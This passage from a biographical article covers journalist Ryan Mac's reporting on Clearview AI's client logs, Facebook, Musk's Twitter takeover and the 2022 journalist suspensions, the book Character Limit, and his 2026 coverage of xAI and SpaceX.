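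BuzzFeed News had already obtained one of Clearview's marketing emails through a public records request in December 2019, so its first story followed the Times's within days. In the email, Clearview told police around the country that it had identified a terrorism suspect in the New York subway in under five seconds. The New York Police Department told BuzzFeed News that it had found the man with its own system, using arrest photos. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, said that several agencies had used Clearview in the case. After two likely agencies denied involvement, he said it was a federal agency that he would not name.

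### The client records

On 27 February the three reporters published their findings from Clearview's logs. The source wanted to stay anonymous for fear of retribution. The logs listed about 2,900 institutions and the number of searches each had run. The reporters counted only institutions with at least one account and one search, which left 2,228 in 27 countries, with nearly 500,000 searches between them.

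Earlier that month, Ton-That had said on Fox Business that the tool was "strictly for law enforcement". BuzzFeed News found more than 200 companies in the records. Macy's, a paying customer, had run over 6,000 searches. Kohl's had run more than 2,000 from 11 accounts, Bank of America more than 1,900, and Walmart nearly 300. A Bank of America spokesperson said the bank was "never" a client. Companies made up only about a tenth of the organizations, so most of Clearview's users were in the public sector. Ton-That's claim was still false, and he had reason to know it, because he had told the same reporters in January that "a handful of private companies" used the software for security.

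Most of the organizations had used free trials, which typically lasted 30 days. Clearview offered these to individual police officers and encouraged them to invite colleagues, so an organization could appear in the logs without its managers knowing. Officers at the New York Police Department had run more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organization, although the department had no contract. The department said its practices neither authorized nor specifically prohibited services like Clearview. Southern Methodist University denied that its campus police used the tool, then admitted after several more questions that an employee had received a test account.

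A name on the list therefore meant that someone there had tried Clearview, not necessarily that the organization had adopted it. The free trials were arguably more alarming than contracts would have been, since a department can't supervise searches it doesn't know about. Police did find the tool useful. A captain in Senoia, Georgia, who had received no training in using it, said it had helped him identify a man suspected of cashing fake checks, and that he never relied on a match alone to get an arrest warrant.

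Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, replied to a long list of questions by saying there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information". He did not identify any, and declined to say more because of a federal investigation. The day before, Clearview had confirmed that an intruder had stolen its client list. US law generally lets journalists publish true information of public importance even if a source broke the law to get it, provided they took no part in the lawbreaking. BuzzFeed News said it had authenticated the logs, and several organizations confirmed their own entries.

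The ACLU (2020) said the list, if confirmed, would be "a privacy, security, and civil liberties nightmare" and urged lawmakers to halt police use of face recognition. In May BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had told a federal court in Illinois it was canceling the accounts of all non-government customers. A story in April 2021 traced use of Clearview's software to nearly 2,000 public agencies in the United States, and another that August covered trials of the software by police abroad.

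Clearview still sells to the US government. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it for missing-person cases months before publishing a procurement notice for six accounts, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. Kimery (2026) also reported, in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, that a prototype could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. In October 2026 the company was fighting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

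For Mac's last widely noticed story at BuzzFeed News, he, McDonald and two colleagues found President Biden's account on the payment app Venmo in less than ten minutes, without a leak. This was in May 2021, two months before Mac left for the Times. Anyone could see the president's contacts because Venmo had no setting for hiding friend lists. Venmo added one a few weeks later.

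## The New York Times, Kate Conger and the reporting on Musk

On 24 June 2021 The New York Times announced that it had hired Mac "to cover tech accountability". *NY Times hires BuzzFeed’s Mac to cover tech accountability* (Roush, 2021) reprinted the note to staff. In it, business editors Ellen Pollock and Pui-Wing Tam said Mac would look into technology companies and "tech billionaires and their ecosystems of influence". They argued that tech's power needed more scrutiny than ever because the industry now employed millions of people, served billions and was worth trillions of dollars. Mac would work from Los Angeles and travel often to San Francisco.

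According to the editors, Amy Julia Harris, who wrote the Stanford class list story with Mac and was by then an investigative reporter at the Times, had once asked how Mac got such good details. Mac credited going to retirement and goodbye parties to meet new sources.

Facebook was still Mac's main subject that fall. In September he and Sheera Frenkel reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved Project Amplify, an effort to show users favorable stories about Facebook in their news feeds. Facebook denied that it had changed its approach. In October they drew on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken from the company. Days after the 2020 election, a Facebook data scientist had estimated that posts alleging fraud made up a tenth of all American views of political material. Facebook said that the people who took part in the subsequent attack on the Capitol,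 and those who incited them, were to blame for it.

### Kate Conger

At the Times, Mac has worked most often with Kate Conger, who joined the paper in 2018 from the technology site Gizmodo. In 2017 she had published the full text of a memo in which James Damore, a Google engineer, criticized the company's diversity programs.

Conger's best-known work at Gizmodo was on military AI. In March 2018, Conger and Dell Cameron revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That defense was narrow, because an analyst who reviews a flagged image may pass it to someone choosing a target. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Conger reported that about a dozen had resigned. In June, Conger reported that Google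 would not renew the contract. Within days, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

Conger had reported on Google much as Mac had reported on Facebook, relying on internal documents and on employees who objected to what their company was doing. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Conger was covering the company for the Times, and Mac had been writing about Musk since 2017.

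### The takeover of Twitter

Musk disclosed in April 2022 that he had bought about 9% of Twitter, and within weeks he agreed to buy the rest for about $44 billion. In July he tried to back out, saying Twitter had misled him about how many of its accounts were fake. Twitter sued to make him go through with the purchase. He agreed to do so shortly before the trial was due to start, took over on 27 October and immediately fired the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and other senior executives.

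Conger, Mac and their colleagues Mike Isaac and Tiffany Hsu published *Two Weeks of Chaos*, a long account of what came next, on 11 November. They reported that, the day after the purchase, Musk told human resources executives to prepare for mass layoffs before 1 November, when employees were due to get bonuses. The executives warned him that this could break employment law and the workers' contracts. Musk's team replied that he was used to going to court and paying penalties. He changed his mind after learning what the penalties might cost, and waited until after the bonus date to lay off about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees. He also worried that some people on the payroll did not exist, and had the chief accounting officer check.

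The reporters did not name most of the people who told them this. Many of those people had just lost their jobs or expected to, which gave them a strong reason to make the new owner look reckless. But several people described the same meetings, and the reporters also had internal documents and chat logs. The part about the bonuses makes Musk look somewhat better than a purely hostile account would, since he listened once somebody showed him the numbers.

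Advertising had supplied about 90% of Twitter's revenue. Mac and Hsu obtained an internal presentation showing that US ad sales in the five weeks from 1 April 2023 were $88 million, down 59% from a year earlier. That November, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, Mac and Conger reported from internal documents that the company, by then called X, could lose as much as $75 million in ad revenue by the end of the year. X said that only $11 million was at risk and that the documents were either outdated or part of an exercise to estimate total exposure. X's objection to the $75 million figure is reasonable because it was a worst-case forecast, but the 59% drop was based on actual sales.

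### The suspensions

On the evening of 15 December 2022, seven weeks after the purchase, Twitter suspended the accounts of about ten journalists, including Mac, Drew Harwell of The Washington Post, Donie O'Sullivan of CNN and Micah Lee of The Intercept.

The dispute was over @ElonJet, an account where a college student, Jack Sweeney, used public flight data to post the movements of Musk's private plane. In November Musk had said he believed in free speech enough to leave the account alone. On 14 December Twitter suspended it and banned people from posting anyone's live location. Musk said a "crazy stalker" had followed a car carrying his young son in Los Angeles. Several of the journalists had been reporting on the suspension, and some had mentioned or linked to @ElonJet's accounts on other sites.

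Musk accused them of posting "assassination coordinates" and said the rules on revealing private information applied to journalists as well as everyone else. He wrote that criticizing him was fine but endangering his family was not. A parent who thinks a stranger has followed his child will understandably want to stop people from tracking him. It is little comfort that the data was already public, because gathering it in one place can make it easier for a stalker to use.

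This argument was about Sweeney's account, but Musk applied it to people who were writing about the account. Reporters can hardly cover a dispute over a website without identifying it. The rule was also only a day old. The link to the stalker was weak as well. The Washington Post found that the confrontation took place at a gas station about 23 hours after @ElonJet had last located the plane.

A spokesman for the Times called the suspensions "questionable and unfortunate" and said neither the paper nor Mac had received an explanation. Officials at the United Nations and the European Union also objected, and Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, reminded Musk that EU law could bring sanctions. Musk then asked Twitter users to vote on when to lift the suspensions. When the most popular answer was "now", he said he had offered too many options and ran the poll again with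 two. "Now" won again, with about 59% of the vote, and Twitter restored Mac's account two days after suspending it. Some of the other journalists had to delete posts before they could use their accounts.

In a 2026 interview excerpted in *Mac of NY Times on covering Elon Musk* (Roush, 2026), the Times asked Mac about complaints from Musk and some readers that its coverage was unfair. "You can't take it personally," Mac said. He had dealt with Musk directly only a handful of times, and expected one of Musk's first instincts to be "to undermine or attack our reporting". Mac thought that very rich and powerful people seldom appreciate scrutiny, and that Musk, unlike most of them, owns a platform on which he can shape public opinion. Mac said Musk's posts had not discouraged him.

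That explains why Musk's complaints don't prove the coverage unfair, but it doesn't show that the coverage is fair. Musk swore at Mac in the Unsworth emails and suspended him from Twitter, so Mac has some reason to resent him. Readers can't tell whether he does, but they can check whether the stories include the company's side and whether the facts are accurate.

### Character Limit

In September 2024 Conger and Mac published a book about the takeover, *Character Limit: How Elon Musk Destroyed Twitter*. The title refers to the maximum length of a tweet and presumably also to Musk's character. The book draws on interviews with people inside the company and around Musk, internal documents, recordings and the court record. The court record includes private text messages that Twitter's lawsuit forced Musk to hand over, so readers can check part of the story themselves.

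Conger and Mac describe Twitter as a company that already had problems before Musk bought it. They begin with Jack Dorsey, a co-founder who ran both Twitter and a payments company, and who fended off an investor's attempt to remove him in 2020. By 2022 Dorsey had stepped down and no longer thought Twitter should be a company. He encouraged Musk to get involved, and publicly called him "the singular solution I trust" when the board accepted Musk's offer.

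Their main argument is that Musk treated Twitter as an engineering problem, like a car or a rocket, when its value depended on how people behaved there and whether advertisers wanted to appear beside them. The clearest example is the new version of Twitter Blue, a subscription that gave anyone a blue check mark for $8 a month. Twitter had previously used the check mark to show that it had confirmed a prominent user's identity, and employees warned that impostors would buy it. Twitter launched the subscription on 9 November 2022, and somebody posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly promptly announced that insulin was free. Twitter stopped taking new subscribers two days after the launch, although the software had worked as designed.

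The word "destroyed" is harder to defend. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, and Twitter kept running, although many former employees had expected it to collapse. This is the best evidence for his view that the company had far too many people. But the month before, in an email to employees, he had valued the business at about $20 billion, less than half of what he paid. In March 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought X in a deal that valued it at $33 billion after debt. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. The title is accurate if it means that Twitter lost its name, most of its staff and much of its advertising, but X itself survived as part of a larger company.

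*Ryan Mac*, a short biography from the book's publisher, Penguin Random House, lists no awards except the Mirror and Polk awards for Mac's earlier Facebook coverage.

### Facial recognition, xAI and SpaceX

Mac's reporting on AI at the Times began with Clearview AI, a company Mac already knew. In 2022 Mac and Kashmir Hill, who had first revealed the company, reported that it had settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database of faces to most private businesses in the United States.

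In March 2023 Hill and Mac published the story of Randal Reid, a Georgia man whom police had stopped on his way to a late Thanksgiving meal. Reid spent six days in jail over designer purses stolen in Louisiana, where he had never been. The detective's warrant application attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. They traced the identification to a Clearview search. Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, said that one false arrest was too many, but that a match should only be the start of a police investigation. Clearview had always said this, and the sheriff's office could have checked where Reid was at the time of the thefts. But if police do not disclose the search, neither a judge nor the accused can ask whether anyone checked the match.

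By 2026 Mac was writing largely about Musk's AI business and the rocket company that had absorbed it. On 10 February Musk told xAI's staff that they would need a factory on the moon to build AI satellites, and a giant catapult to launch them. The Times heard the meeting, and Conger and Mac (2026) quoted him at length in *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*. Musk said the plan would give xAI more power for its AI than any other company had. He did not explain how anyone could build the factory. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

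The week before the speech, Musk had said he was merging xAI into SpaceX to put AI data centers in space. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors had an interest in whether he was describing a real project. Conger and Mac gave some reasons for doubt. Two former SpaceX executives, speaking anonymously, said the moon had never been a main focus of the company. Musk had also predicted in 2016 that SpaceX would send cargo to Mars by 2018, which it still hasn't done.

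Musk told the same meeting that X had about 600 million monthly users, a figure the Times could not verify. Before he bought the company, Twitter had reported 237.8 million daily users who could see ads. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the monthly count includes people who open X only once a month. Musk said most people came only occasionally, when something big was happening in the world. He expected X to have "well over a billion" daily users eventually.

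SpaceX went public in June. Mac reported that it was offering more than 555 million shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total. In a story with Mike Isaac, he examined the company's heavy spending and losses, which had led people to question whether it could justify its valuation. The shares still rose 20% on the first day, and Mac and Ben Casselman reported that Musk's fortune had passed a trillion dollars.

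SpaceX then exercised an option to buy Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, in an all-stock deal that Mac covered with Gregory Schmidt. *Musk's Next Move May Be a Megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, by Ewing and Mac, looked at whether Musk might combine his two biggest companies. Legal experts told them that some shareholders might object but could do little about it. At SpaceX, Musk controls 82% of the votes, according to the journalist Taylor Lorenz.

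Lorenz, who called Mac the main Times reporter covering SpaceX, interviewed Mac on the podcast *Power User* about the offering, Musk's control of the company and the plan for data centers in orbit, which experts doubt. Mac also discussed Musk with Josh Kovensky and Joe Ragazzo on 19 June, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Wants to Be A Trillionaire?*

The Times announced in October 2026 that it had hired two reporters to cover AI companies, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team*. Grace Kay would cover Musk's AI efforts from New York, and Cory Weinberg would cover Anthropic from San Francisco. Both came from The Information, a technology news site, where Kay had reported on Tesla and SpaceX.
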